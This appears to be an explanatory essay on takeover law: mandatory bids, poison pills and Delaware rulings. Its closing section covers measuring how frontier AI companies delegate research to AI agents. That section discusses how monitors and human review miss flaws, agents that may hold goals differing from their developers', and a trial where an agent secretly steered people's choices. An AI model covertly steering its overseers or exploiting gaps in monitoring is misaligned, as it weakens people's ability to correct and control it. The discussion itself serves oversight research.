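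South Korea is debating how much of a company a mandatory bid should cover. It adopted a mandatory bid rule in 1997 and abolished it a year later, during the Asian financial crisis, when international lenders feared that the rule would deter buyers of failing companies. A bill now before the National Assembly would bring the rule back and require anyone taking control to make an offer large enough to reach 50 percent plus one share. Lee (2026), in *Why Korea's mandatory tender offer plan is drawing global scrutiny*, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, where the buyer pays a premium for the largest owner's 40 shares and then needs only 11 of the other 60.

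Two international investor groups have asked lawmakers to let minority shareholders sell all their shares. If the buyer paid 13 a share for a 40 percent block of the pump company, the bill would require it to spend another 130 million, while an offer for every remaining share could cost 780 million. The higher cost would discourage some buyers, and the government wants more of them. On 13 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung called hostile takeovers the most important mechanism for normalizing the market, as Ji (2026) reports in *Hostile takeovers 'most important tool' to normalize Korean stock market, Lee says*.

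### Ways around the threshold

The simplest way to avoid a mandatory bid is to stop just short of the threshold. If three quarters of the other shares are voted, a holder of 29.9 percent of the pump company needs 21.6 percent of the other votes for a majority, and a holder of 30.1 percent needs 21.3 percent. The two have almost the same power, but only the second must be ready to pay 838.8 million for the remaining shares. The bid rule limits the stake a buyer can build without making an offer, but it does not stop a 29.9 percent holder, who has long since had to disclose its stake, from choosing the directors.

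In some EU countries, a buyer can cross the mandatory-bid threshold cheaply. Article 5 of the Takeover Bids Directive removes the duty to bid if the buyer gained control through a voluntary offer to all shareholders for all their shares. The European Commission's review of the directive found that buyers were exploiting this exemption, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. They built a stake close to the threshold, then made a voluntary offer at a low price. The few acceptances they received took them over the threshold, and they did not have to make another bid.

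ACS, a Spanish construction group, used a low offer to gain control of its German rival Hochtief. In September 2010 it owned just under 30 percent of Hochtief and offered to exchange its own shares for the rest at little or no premium. Few Hochtief shareholders accepted, but enough did for ACS to pass 30 percent early the next year. German law set no limit on what it could buy after that, and by the middle of 2011 it owned more than half.

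The same plan would fail in Britain, where a voluntary offer must lapse unless it brings the bidder above 50 percent. The pump company's buyer would need more than 20.1 million acceptances, and a poor offer would not attract them. Even a holder who passed 30 percent another way would trigger Rule 9 by buying on the exchange. Under an allowance for slow purchases, a buyer in ACS's position would have had to spread its purchases over several years or make a new bid. Roth and colleagues list low offers and creeping purchases between 30 and 50 percent among the problems that EU lawmakers have still not taken up.

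### Who should get the control premium

Economists disagree about whether a mandatory bid is worth having, and much of the disagreement goes back to a comparison that Lucian Bebchuk published in 1994. Under what he called the market rule, a controlling shareholder may sell its block at any price and the other shareholders have no say. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the other shareholders may sell on the same terms as the controller. The comparison depends on the private benefits of control, which are gains that only the controller receives, such as well-paid posts or contracts with its own firms.

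Suppose a founder owns 40 percent of the pump company, and two possible buyers appear. One would run the company badly and take a great deal of value out of it, while the other would run it better.

| | Founder stays | Harmful buyer | Useful buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of all the shares | 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Controller's private benefits | 60 | 170 | 40 |
| Total | 1,060 | 970 | 1,140 |
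| Value of the 40% block to its owner, with the benefits | 460 | 490 | 480 |

Under the market rule, both buyers can succeed, because each values the block at more than the founder's 460 million. The useful buyer adds 80 million to the total, while the harmful one reduces it by 90 million. The other shareholders bear that loss, since their 60 million shares fall from 10 to 8 each.

The founder will not sell for less than 460 million, or 11.50 a share, and the equal-opportunity rule requires a buyer to offer every shareholder that price. Either buyer would therefore have to pay 1,150 million for the company. It is worth 970 million to one and 1,140 million to the other, so neither can buy it without a loss.

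In general, let *a* be the fraction of the shares in the block, *V* the value of all the shares and *B* the private benefits, with subscript 1 for the seller and 2 for the buyer. A sale increases the total when *V*₂ + *B*₂ > *V*₁ + *B*₁. Under the market rule it goes through when *aV*₂ + *B*₂ > *aV*₁ + *B*₁, so a buyer with large enough private benefits can win however much the other shareholders lose. Under the equal-opportunity rule it goes through when *V*₂ + *B*₂ > *V*₁ + *B*₁/*a*. Because *a* is less than one, this rule prevents every harmful sale and some useful ones. The smaller the block, the more sales it prevents. If the founder owned 20 percent, the same 60 million of benefits would add 300 million to the price of the whole company, instead of 150 million.

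Bebchuk concluded that neither rule is better in every market. Which one does less damage depends on whether buyers tend to manage companies better or merely take more private benefits, which are hard to observe.

Mandatory bids compare better in a creeping acquisition, where there is no founder to compensate. With *B*₁ at zero, the equal-opportunity test is the same as the test for a larger total. The harmful buyer could quietly collect 30 million shares at 10, lose 60 million on them, take 170 million out of the company and come out 110 million ahead. If it had to offer 10 to everyone, all the shareholders would accept, and it would pay 1,000 million for a company worth 970 million to it. The useful buyer could make the same offer at little risk, because shareholders who expected the price to reach 11 would keep their shares.

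In practice the useful buyer would still need 700 million on hand in case they did not believe it, and some capable buyers cannot raise that much. Roth and colleagues think mandatory bids make takeovers more expensive and are on the whole bad for the takeover market. They also report that such bids have become rare, since most buyers now agree terms with the board and make a voluntary offer. That may mean the rule works, but nobody can count the useful takeovers it has deterred.

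### Why the United States has no general rule

American courts have mostly followed the market rule. In 1979 a minority shareholder of Gable Industries asked New York's highest court to rule on the sale of a controlling 44.4 percent stake for $15 a share, when the market price was $7.38. The judges ruled that controlling shareholders could keep the premium as long as they did not sell to a looter or otherwise act in bad faith. They thought that requiring an equal offer to everyone would be so radical a change that it was a matter for the legislature.

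The U.S. Senate's *Impact of Corporate Takeovers* (1985) records a proposal to Congress by Martin Lipton, the lawyer who had described the uses of a 4.9 percent stake in 1977. He wanted to bar anyone from going above 5 percent of a company without offering every shareholder the same price. His proposal would have let passive institutions go to 10 percent if they stayed out of any takeover of that company for five years. He also wanted one vote for every share, and access to the company's proxy forms for holders of 3 percent who wished to nominate directors.

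He objected most to the two-tier offer, in which a bidder paid more for the first half of the shares than for the rest, so shareholders rushed to sell. In its takeover of Marathon Oil, U.S. Steel had offered $125 a share for about half of the company and $90 for the remainder. Michael Bradley, a finance professor, told the senators that this was fairer than it sounded. Holders of 95 percent of the shares had accepted, the law made the bidder buy the same proportion of each holder's shares, and all of them received an average of about $108 a share. Louis Lowenstein, a law professor, replied that those who had missed out were all small shareholders.

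The 5 percent figure drew more criticism. Senator Howard Metzenbaum pointed out that IBM had held 20 percent of Rolm, a telephone equipment maker, and Warren Buffett 13 percent of the Washington Post, with no hostile bid in either case. Lowenstein preferred 10 percent. Lipton's rule would have made buyers pay for control when their stake was usually far too small to provide it. It would also have exempted purchases that management approved. Rule 9 has no such exception, which would have made the American version protect directors as well as shareholders. An executive whose company had grown through acquisitions argued the opposing case that many firms are better run because their managers never know when a bidder will call.

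In July 1986 the SEC (1986) asked for comments on whether large purchases made during a tender offer, or soon after one, should have to follow the tender offer rules. This was much narrower than a general duty to bid. A court had allowed a bidder to end its tender offer and immediately buy almost a third of the company directly from shareholders and on the exchange. A year later, in his *Testimony of Martin Lipton Before the Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance* (1987), Lipton complained that the administration opposed even limited reforms. Congress had at least 19 takeover bills before it by then, but none of them led to a general duty to bid.

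A few states, including Pennsylvania, adopted rules that give shareholders a right to be bought out by a large new holder. Most American companies came to rely instead on the poison pill, a plan that dilutes any holder whose stake passes a limit the board has set. Under Rule 9, a buyer can go past 30 percent by offering to buy everyone else's shares, but a buyer facing a pill must first either persuade the directors to withdraw it or get them replaced.

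## Poison pills and the dispute over entrenchment

A poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, is a defense that directors can usually adopt without asking shareholders. Martin Lipton devised it in the early 1980s, when bidders were making two-tier offers like the one for Marathon Oil. Supporters think it gives directors time to bargain for a better price. Critics think it lets directors entrench themselves, protecting their own positions at the shareholders' expense.

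### How a pill dilutes a buyer

Suppose the pump company's board adopts a pill with a 15 percent trigger, the usual level according to Open Casebook's *Moran v. Household International*. Shareholders receive one right for each share. Each right transfers with its share and is worth almost nothing while nobody holds 15 percent. If the board approves of a buyer, it can cancel the rights for a token payment, typically a fraction of a cent each.

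If a buyer reaches 15 million shares without approval, its own rights become void. In the simplest version of a pill, the board then exchanges each of the other 85 million rights for one new share, free. The company now has 185 million shares, so the buyer's 15 million are 8.1 percent. The company is still worth 1 billion, which makes each share worth about 5.41 and cuts the value of the buyer's stake from 150 million to about 81 million. The other shareholders gain the 69 million that the buyer loses. If they vote three quarters of their shares, the buyer needs 44 percent of their votes to win, up from 38 percent.

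Many pills also let the other shareholders buy new shares at half price. If each right bought one share at 5, they would pay the company 425 million, and the buyer's stake would be worth about 116 million. A board can dilute the buyer more by letting each right buy more shares, but the other shareholders would have to raise the money, and any who did not would also be diluted, which a free exchange avoids.

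A buyer who understands these calculations stops at 14.9 percent, so boards almost never have to carry out the threat. To go further, the buyer must persuade the directors to cancel the rights or persuade shareholders to elect directors who will.

### From Household to Airgas

In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a pill that Household's board had adopted before any bid arrived. The SEC had filed a brief supporting the challengers. The judges were reassured that a bidder could still replace the directors, who all stood for election every year. They also warned that the board would have to justify itself again if it refused to cancel the pill when faced with a real bid.

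Household's pill would have done little to stop a creeping acquisition, because it penalized a buyer only for later merging the company into its own. If that happened, Household's shareholders could buy the merged firm's shares at half price. The financier James Goldsmith got around a similar pill in 1985 by buying a majority of the paper company Crown Zellerbach and not merging it. Boards then added the feature described above, which dilutes a buyer for crossing the trigger.

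Delaware judges review pills under a two-part test from the same year. The directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and that their response was proportionate. The test is stricter than the usual review of business decisions because directors facing a takeover have a personal interest in keeping their seats.

Courts accept creeping control as a threat that can justify a pill. In *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick (2021) recounts a dispute over the bookseller Barnes & Noble. The investment firm Yucaipa held 17.8 percent and had disclosed that it might buy as much as half. Another fund, which had followed Yucaipa into earlier investments, raised its stake from 6.4 to 17.4 percent. Together the two funds held more than the founder, who had about 30 percent. The board adopted a pill with a 20 percent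 trigger that exempted the founder's existing stake, and a judge upheld it in 2010.

Selectica, a small software company, adopted a much lower trigger of 4.99 percent. It hoped to set large past tax losses against future profits, but American tax law restricts the use of such losses after a large shift in ownership among holders of 5 percent or more. Trilogy, another software firm, already owned about 6 percent and deliberately bought more in December 2008. The board exchanged the other shareholders' rights for new shares. According to Hunton's *Delaware Court Upholds Triggering of Rights Plan*, this cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7 to 3.3 percent and halted trading in Selectica's shares for a month. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the board's actions in 2010 but, as the law firm Bayard (2010) noted, declined to approve 4.99 percent triggers in general.

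The dispute over Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, raised the question of how long a board can keep a pill in place. In February 2010 its rival Air Products offered $60 a share in cash. It raised the offer in steps to $70 in December, 61 percent above the price before its bid became public. Airgas's directors thought the company was worth at least $78 a share in a sale. In September the shareholders had elected three Air Products nominees, but Airgas had a staggered board, so the other directors stayed. One of the nominees told the directors, "We have to protect the pill," and all three sided with the rest of the board after asking for another opinion from an investment bank.

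In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (Chandler, 2011), Judge William Chandler reluctantly ruled for the board. He found that most shareholders would probably have sold and that they had all the information they needed, and he had "a hard time believing" that a low price alone was a threat. But the Delaware Supreme Court had accepted that shareholders might sell too cheaply because they did not believe the directors' valuation. It had also rejected a 1988 ruling under which a board would normally have to remove a pill once it had had time to look for a better alternative.

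One of the nominees gave a better reason for keeping the pill. Without it, he said, 51 percent of shareholders might sell and leave the other 49 percent with little choice. A shareholder who thinks $70 is too low may still sell for fear of being left with a minority stake under a new owner. A bidder can reduce this pressure by promising to buy the remaining shares at the same price. Air Products said it would do so, but Chandler noted that nothing guaranteed this.

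Chandler denied that his ruling let a board refuse a bid forever. Holders of a third of Airgas's shares could call a special meeting, and holders of 67 percent of all the shares could remove the directors. But directors and officers held more than 10 percent, so an opponent would have needed about three quarters of the other shares, with unvoted shares in effect counting against removal.

### Sotheby's and Williams

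Dan Loeb's activist hedge fund, Third Point, owned just under 10 percent of the auction house Sotheby's in 2013, and several other funds were buying at the same time. According to Potter Anderson's *Third Point LLC v. Ruprecht* (2014), the board's pill limited holders who filed Schedule 13D to 10 percent but let those who filed the shorter Schedule 13G own up to 20 percent. The pill lasted a year and exempted offers for the whole company.

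Loeb asked for permission to buy up to 20 percent, and the board refused. By then the danger of several funds creeping into control together had passed. According to *Rights Plans and Proxy Contests* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the judge relied instead on "negative control", the possibility that a 20 percent holder would sway major decisions without a formal veto. He declined to stop the annual meeting. Three days later Sotheby's settled, giving Loeb's side three board seats and letting Third Point own up to 15 percent.

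The two limits troubled the judge because holders who file the short form may be more likely to support management. According to LawFuel's *Delaware Court Refused To Enjoin Sotherbys Over Poison Pill Trial*, he set the question aside because no other shareholder owned more than Third Point.

The pipeline operator Williams went much further in March 2020. Its shares had fallen by about 55 percent since January as the pandemic spread and oil prices collapsed. A retired takeover lawyer on the board proposed a pill to keep activists away for a year, although the company knew of no activist threat. The directors discussed it for about an hour one evening and adopted it in forty minutes the next. Most of them later admitted they had not read its main terms before the lawsuit.

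The pill had a 5 percent trigger and counted options as well as shares. It treated investors as acting in concert if they knowingly behaved "in parallel" toward a common goal relating to control, each took account of the other's conduct, and the board found one further sign, such as attending the same meetings. A "daisy chain" clause linked anyone who acted with the same third party. Suppose funds A, B and C each own 2 percent of the pump company. If B cooperates with both A and C, all three count as one holder with 6 percent, even if A has never heard of C. The pill would not have covered the ten funds that run the same voting software without knowing about each other, because its test for acting in concert required each investor to be aware of the other's conduct.

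McCormick struck the pill down in February 2021, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her decision later that year. The directors had wanted to prevent activism in general and spare managers from short-term demands. She held that directors could not treat all activism as a threat, since that amounted to claiming that they knew better than shareholders how to vote. Vague fears of short-term demands from hypothetical activists were not enough either. She assumed that rapid, secret buying could justify a defense but found this pill disproportionate. She objected more to the concert clause than to the trigger. A 5 percent holder of Williams had about $650 million invested, enough to pay for a serious campaign, but the clause made it risky for an activist to ask other shareholders what they thought before starting one.

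For each of these pills, the table shows how much support a holder just below the trigger would need from other voters if three quarters of the other shares were voted.

| Company | Trigger | Outcome in court | Support needed just below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 1985 | 20% | Upheld | 33% |
| Barnes & Noble, 2010 | 20% | Upheld | 33% |
| Selectica, 2010 | 4.99% | Upheld, to protect tax losses | 47% |
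| Airgas, 2011 | 15% | Upheld against a cash bid for every share | 38% |
| Sotheby's, 2014 | 10% for activists, 20% for passive holders | Judge declined to intervene | 43% or 33% |
| Williams, 2021 | 5%, with a broad concert clause | Struck down | 47% |

A lower trigger makes a block less useful in an election, but it does not prevent a campaign like Engine No. 1's at Exxon, which depended on persuading larger shareholders. A clause that makes it risky to persuade other shareholders can therefore protect directors better than a low trigger.

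### A private rule beside the public ones

A Schedule 13D filing only informs shareholders about a large buyer, while a poison pill stops the buyer before control passes. A board can put a pill in force within a day, without waiting for a regulator. Twitter's directors adopted one with a 15 percent trigger in April 2022, the day after Elon Musk's offer for the company became public.

Directors also write the pill's definitions. Williams's board defined ownership and acting in concert more broadly than federal law did, and in 2023 the SEC declined to broaden its own definitions in similar ways. A board can respond to a trick that regulators have missed, such as hiding a stake in swaps, but it can also write exceptions for its friends. Williams's concert clause excluded the company's own directors and officers when they acted in those roles, and Barnes & Noble's pill held every other large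 shareholder to a smaller stake than the founder's.

Shareholders have some influence over a board's use of poison pills. Williams's chair was re-elected in April 2020 with only 67 percent of the votes, after ISS recommended voting against him because of the pill. All of Williams's directors stood for election every year, but a staggered board gives shareholders fewer chances to object. Lawsuits also take time, and the Williams ruling came eleven months into the pill's planned twelve-month term.

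Britain relies on public rules instead of poison pills. The Takeover Code generally bars a board from frustrating an actual or imminent bid without shareholders' approval, and its mandatory bid rule protects shareholders from creeping control.

Some American scholars have proposed pills that would work more like disclosure rules. Their main example is the department store chain J.C. Penney, where two investors acquired more than a quarter of the shares in 2010 before the ten-day filing window closed. Guhan Subramanian, who testified for Williams's directors, had suggested a 5 percent trigger that would exempt any holder who disclosed its stake within two days. John Coffee and Darius Palia discussed a "window-closing" pill that would penalize only those who kept buying past about 5 percent before filing. McCormick did not decide whether such pills would be legal, but worried that if gaps in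 federal law were reason enough, every listed company could justify adopting one at any time.

A window-closing pill would penalize late disclosure much more heavily than the SEC penalized Musk's trust. In a one-for-one exchange, someone caught with an undisclosed 5.1 percent of the pump company would lose about 25 million of a 51 million stake. But such a pill adds less now that the SEC has shortened the filing window, as it did in 2024. A buyer that made an honest mistake would also depend on leniency from the directors it might want to replace.

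### Do pills help shareholders or directors?

A board that refuses a bid risks losing the premium shareholders have been offered. Suppose a bidder offers 13 for each share of the pump company, which trades at 10. If the board refuses, the bidder will either raise its offer to 14 or leave, in which case the price returns to 10. Refusing benefits shareholders on average only if the chance of a higher offer is above three in four. More generally, this chance must exceed the premium already offered divided by the premium the board hopes to get, here 3 divided by 4.

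The directors have different incentives. If the nine of them own half a million shares in total, they gain 1.5 million from the offer of 13. If each earns 300,000 a year in fees, together they lose 2.7 million a year when the buyer replaces them. They may honestly believe that 13 is too low, but they would have a financial reason to refuse it even if they thought it was fair.

Airgas's refusal of Air Products' bid hurt some shareholders and helped others. Chandler thought the pill had helped the board push the bid up by $10 a share. After Air Products gave up, the share price fell below $70, so shareholders who needed cash at that point lost money because the board had refused. In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to pay $143 a share, a gain of about 16 percent a year over $70, before dividends, while the S&P 500 index had risen about 10 percent a year. The board turned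 out to be right, but one case does not show how often boards are right, and companies whose bidders left for good attract less attention.

The first larger studies used share prices. In 1988 Michael Ryngaert, and separately Paul Malatesta and Ralph Walkling, found that prices fell by less than 1 percent on average when companies announced pills, which suggests that investors expected some harm. Such announcements are also a sign that directors expect a bid, which tends to raise the price, so the pill's true effect may have been worse than the studies could detect.

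Robert Comment and William Schwert found evidence for the bargaining argument in 1995. Using data up to 1991, they estimated how likely companies were to receive a takeover bid, given their size, performance and other features, and compared those with and without pills. They found that pills had not systematically deterred takeovers and were associated with higher premiums for selling shareholders. Premiums were higher even when the calculation included companies that nobody took over, which answers the objection that a pill might raise the price of successful bids while deterring others.

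Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell reached a less favorable result in 2009. They counted how many of six provisions each company had, including a poison pill and a staggered board, and found that companies with more of them had lower market values relative to their assets. This count cannot isolate the effect of the pill. Low value may also cause the defenses, since a weak company may adopt them because its low share price makes it an easy target.

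In a 2019 study, Emiliano Catan followed companies over time and found that those adopting poison pills when no bid was in sight had usually lost value beforehand. Neither adopting nor dropping a pill seemed to change their value afterwards.

A deeper problem, which John Coates set out in 2000, is that companies without a pill can adopt one as soon as they need it. Many keep a draft ready, known as a pill "on the shelf", as Williams did. A study comparing companies with and without pills would therefore find little difference even if pills were a powerful defense, because most of the companies without one are just as well protected.

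This also makes adoption figures hard to interpret. Morgan Stanley told Williams's directors that 946 American companies had active pills at the end of 2009 and 55 at the end of 2019. Shareholders and proxy advisers had pressed boards to drop them, but boards lost little by doing so. McCormick noted that 21 companies adopted pills between 13 March and 6 April 2020, when share prices collapsed, and that 13 of them already faced an activist. Of the plans in Morgan Stanley's data, 76 percent had triggers between 15 and 20 percent, and 2 percent had triggers below 10 percent.

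Staggered boards offer a better comparison, because a company usually cannot create one quickly or without its shareholders' consent. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000 and found that 61 percent of targets with an effective staggered board stayed independent, compared with 34 percent of the others. They estimated that such boards reduced target shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent in the nine months after a bid. Nearly all the targets could use a pill, so the difference reflects how quickly a bidder could replace the directors who controlled the pill.

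That study covers only companies that received a hostile bid, and the effect on other companies could differ. A staggered board might let managers invest for the long term, or let them neglect the business. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies that adopted or abandoned staggered boards and found no evidence in 2017 that having one lowered a company's value. Some firms, such as those that invested heavily in research, rose in value after adopting one.

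## Measuring and reporting decisions delegated to AI

Disclosure forms, mandatory bids and poison pills all depend on a number that people can check, the percentage of votes a holder controls. There is no agreed equivalent for the decisions that an institution delegates to AI. Kulveit and colleagues, who warned that people could lose influence over institutions that still seem to work, suggested some measures. For companies, they would track the fraction of major decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. For governments, they would track the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security services. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

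The word "primarily" would be hard to apply. Suppose the pump company's board makes 20 major decisions in a year, and an AI system writes the analysis and recommendation for each. If the directors approve all 20, the company could report that AI made none of them, because the directors voted, or all of them, because only the AI system worked out what to do. English judges face a similar difficulty with boards that always follow an adviser. Spending is easier to count because payments leave records, but the company would still have to define supervision. If a manager sets a limit of 1 million a month and an AI system chooses every supplier within it, the company could count the whole million as supervised or unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues left open how to tell AI that strengthens people's judgment from AI that replaces it.

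### Work, review and decisions

A more detailed proposal appeared in November 2026, covering only the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are passing their own research and development (R&D) to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little help. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Their main fear is that a company will unknowingly hand its research to agents whose goals differ from its own, and that those agents will then influence the training and testing of their successors.

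Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between delegating work, review and decision-making to AI. Work includes writing research code and preparing training data. Review means checking what agents produce and watching them for harmful behavior. Decision-making means choosing research questions and experiments, and approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. By their account, AI already does nearly all of the work and a growing share of the review. People still make the major decisions, but they may increasingly base them on results that AI systems produced and other AI systems checked.

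Companies have a strong reason to keep delegating more decisions to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would let a session finish in a fifth of the time.

Companies now choose what to publish about the decisions they delegate to AI and when to publish it, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a common standard, and they propose seven measures as a starting point.

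| What people may be handing over | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Review | The share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers |
| Review | The time between an agent's harmful action and a person's fix |
| Choice of research | The automation level of each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Choice of research | The computing power that agents can spend on experiments without approval, and their access to training runs and tests |
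| Approval of major steps | A list of the decisions that the company reserves for people |
| Approval of major steps | The share of planted bad proposals that human approvers reject |
| Approval of major steps | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

The computing-power measure is close to the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track, since computing power is one of the main things an AI company buys. The list of reserved decisions would be the easiest item to produce. It might include large training runs, releases and any weakening of the checks on agents. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but has not said which ones.

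### How much of the research AI leads

The automation levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in which Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. (O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation.) The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and put the pieces together. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

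Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applied this scale to the company. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work and ran none of the measured work entirely by itself.

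*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), explains where the 26% figure comes from. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level. Anthropic's own AI system therefore estimated how much Anthropic relies on it. The evaluator may miss the first Claude's mistakes if both tend to make the same ones.

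Even an accurate figure would not give the share of delegated decisions, because people still approve the output at level 4. Anywhere from none to all of the 26 percent could be delegated in the sense used here, depending on how often Anthropic's researchers think a result through before accepting it. Some work at level 3 could be delegated too, since a hurried researcher can approve a large piece of a task without thinking it through as easily as a whole one.

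An average can also hide where AI is in charge. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people take part in each line at several points. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two lines and six in another, so that two lines run from start to finish with people only supervising. The laboratory would report 26 percent in either case, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag the fully AI-led lines.

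Other common measures are no longer informative. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, so that figure can hardly rise. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organization, but such a ratio can keep growing without any change in who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read. People read almost none of that text, but a computer checked the final proof. A lack of human reading is therefore weak evidence of poor checking in mathematics,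 but it is more worrying in decisions about hiring or lending, where no program can prove the answer right.

Anthropic also reported that, in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and 12 percent of the computing power used by AI-run research. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company describes computing power as one of the inputs that outsiders can verify most easily.

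Verification has still been hard to get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to private data when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold details that could help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that the assessment was originally meant to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that this part was dropped midway.

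In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two judgments are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But readers without access to the private data have to take both on trust.

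### How much agent activity people read

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff review about 0.0001 percent of agent activity, or less. Anthropic published the figures behind this estimate, but not the total number of transcripts. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or between 0.00005 and 0.0001 percent of that total.

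The arithmetic is correct, but the figure covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It excludes engineers who check their own agents' work and together probably read far more than 50 transcripts a week. The 50 are the most urgent cases left after AI systems have filtered and summarized the flags, not a random sample. If they are well chosen, they could reveal most of the serious problems, which even 50,000 badly chosen transcripts could miss.

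Counting the decisions that monitors block has the same weakness. In August 2026 one of Anthropic's systems screened more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. We can't judge whether that is a good result without knowing how many it should have blocked, which can't be worked out from the total.

### Planting mistakes to see who catches them

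Pistillo and colleagues would measure how well review works by planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, and counting how many get through. This is an old idea. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake weapons to the images on airport screeners' X-ray screens to see how many they spot, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results somebody else already knows.

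Testing the whole chain of oversight can give a much worse result than testing each step. Suppose automated monitors cover 95 percent of agent activity, flag 80 percent of the flaws they see, and pass half of those flags on to people, who recognize 90 percent of them. Multiplying the four rates shows that only 34 percent of the flaws are caught, although only the 50 percent rate looks low on its own.

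Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review the work after those monitors. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A team that catches half of the planted flaws therefore probably catches no more than half of the real ones that are equally hard to spot.

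The proposal also includes a measure of the time until somebody fixes a problem, since detecting it does not stop it. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. About nine tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a company that reported only the time until review would have made its response look almost immediate.

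Pistillo and colleagues also worry that an incident could produce more flags than people can review. If it produced 5,000 and people could handle only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. But that backlog would build up only if people had to read every flag. Automated filters already dispose of nearly all of the 100,000 flags that Anthropic's monitors produce each week, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Their better point is that a sudden rise in review time would warn a government that a company was losing control.

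A company can test the people who approve major steps by planting a bad proposal. For example, an agent recommends releasing a model whose safety results contain a serious error, and the company records whether the responsible executive refuses. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favored. That figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, because some of those people would have picked the same option anyway. Comparing them with people whose agent had no secret preference would show how much the agent changed their choices.

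### Who decides in everyday use

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures delegation among users of Claude Code, its programming agent. The study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It labeled each decision as planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run, and credited it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

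Merging these into a single percentage would make the result depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with ten planning and ten execution decisions, split between the person and Claude at the average rates, Claude makes 11 of the 20 decisions, or 55 percent. If the classifier divided the same execution work into 90 smaller decisions, Claude's share would rise to 75 percent.

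The study also gives a reason not to treat heavy delegation as a loss of control. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. Yet the classifiers could verify success in only 15 percent of novice sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions by people with at least intermediate skill. People who delegated more work per instruction also tended to know better what they wanted. However, the study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which are a large part of all use, and a transcript cannot show how much a user thought before agreeing to a plan.

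The way people use AI can also change quickly. In one economic report, Anthropic found that people on its chat service, Claude.ai, handed over whole tasks more often than they worked through them with the AI. In the next report, which ran to November 2025, working through tasks with the AI was more common.

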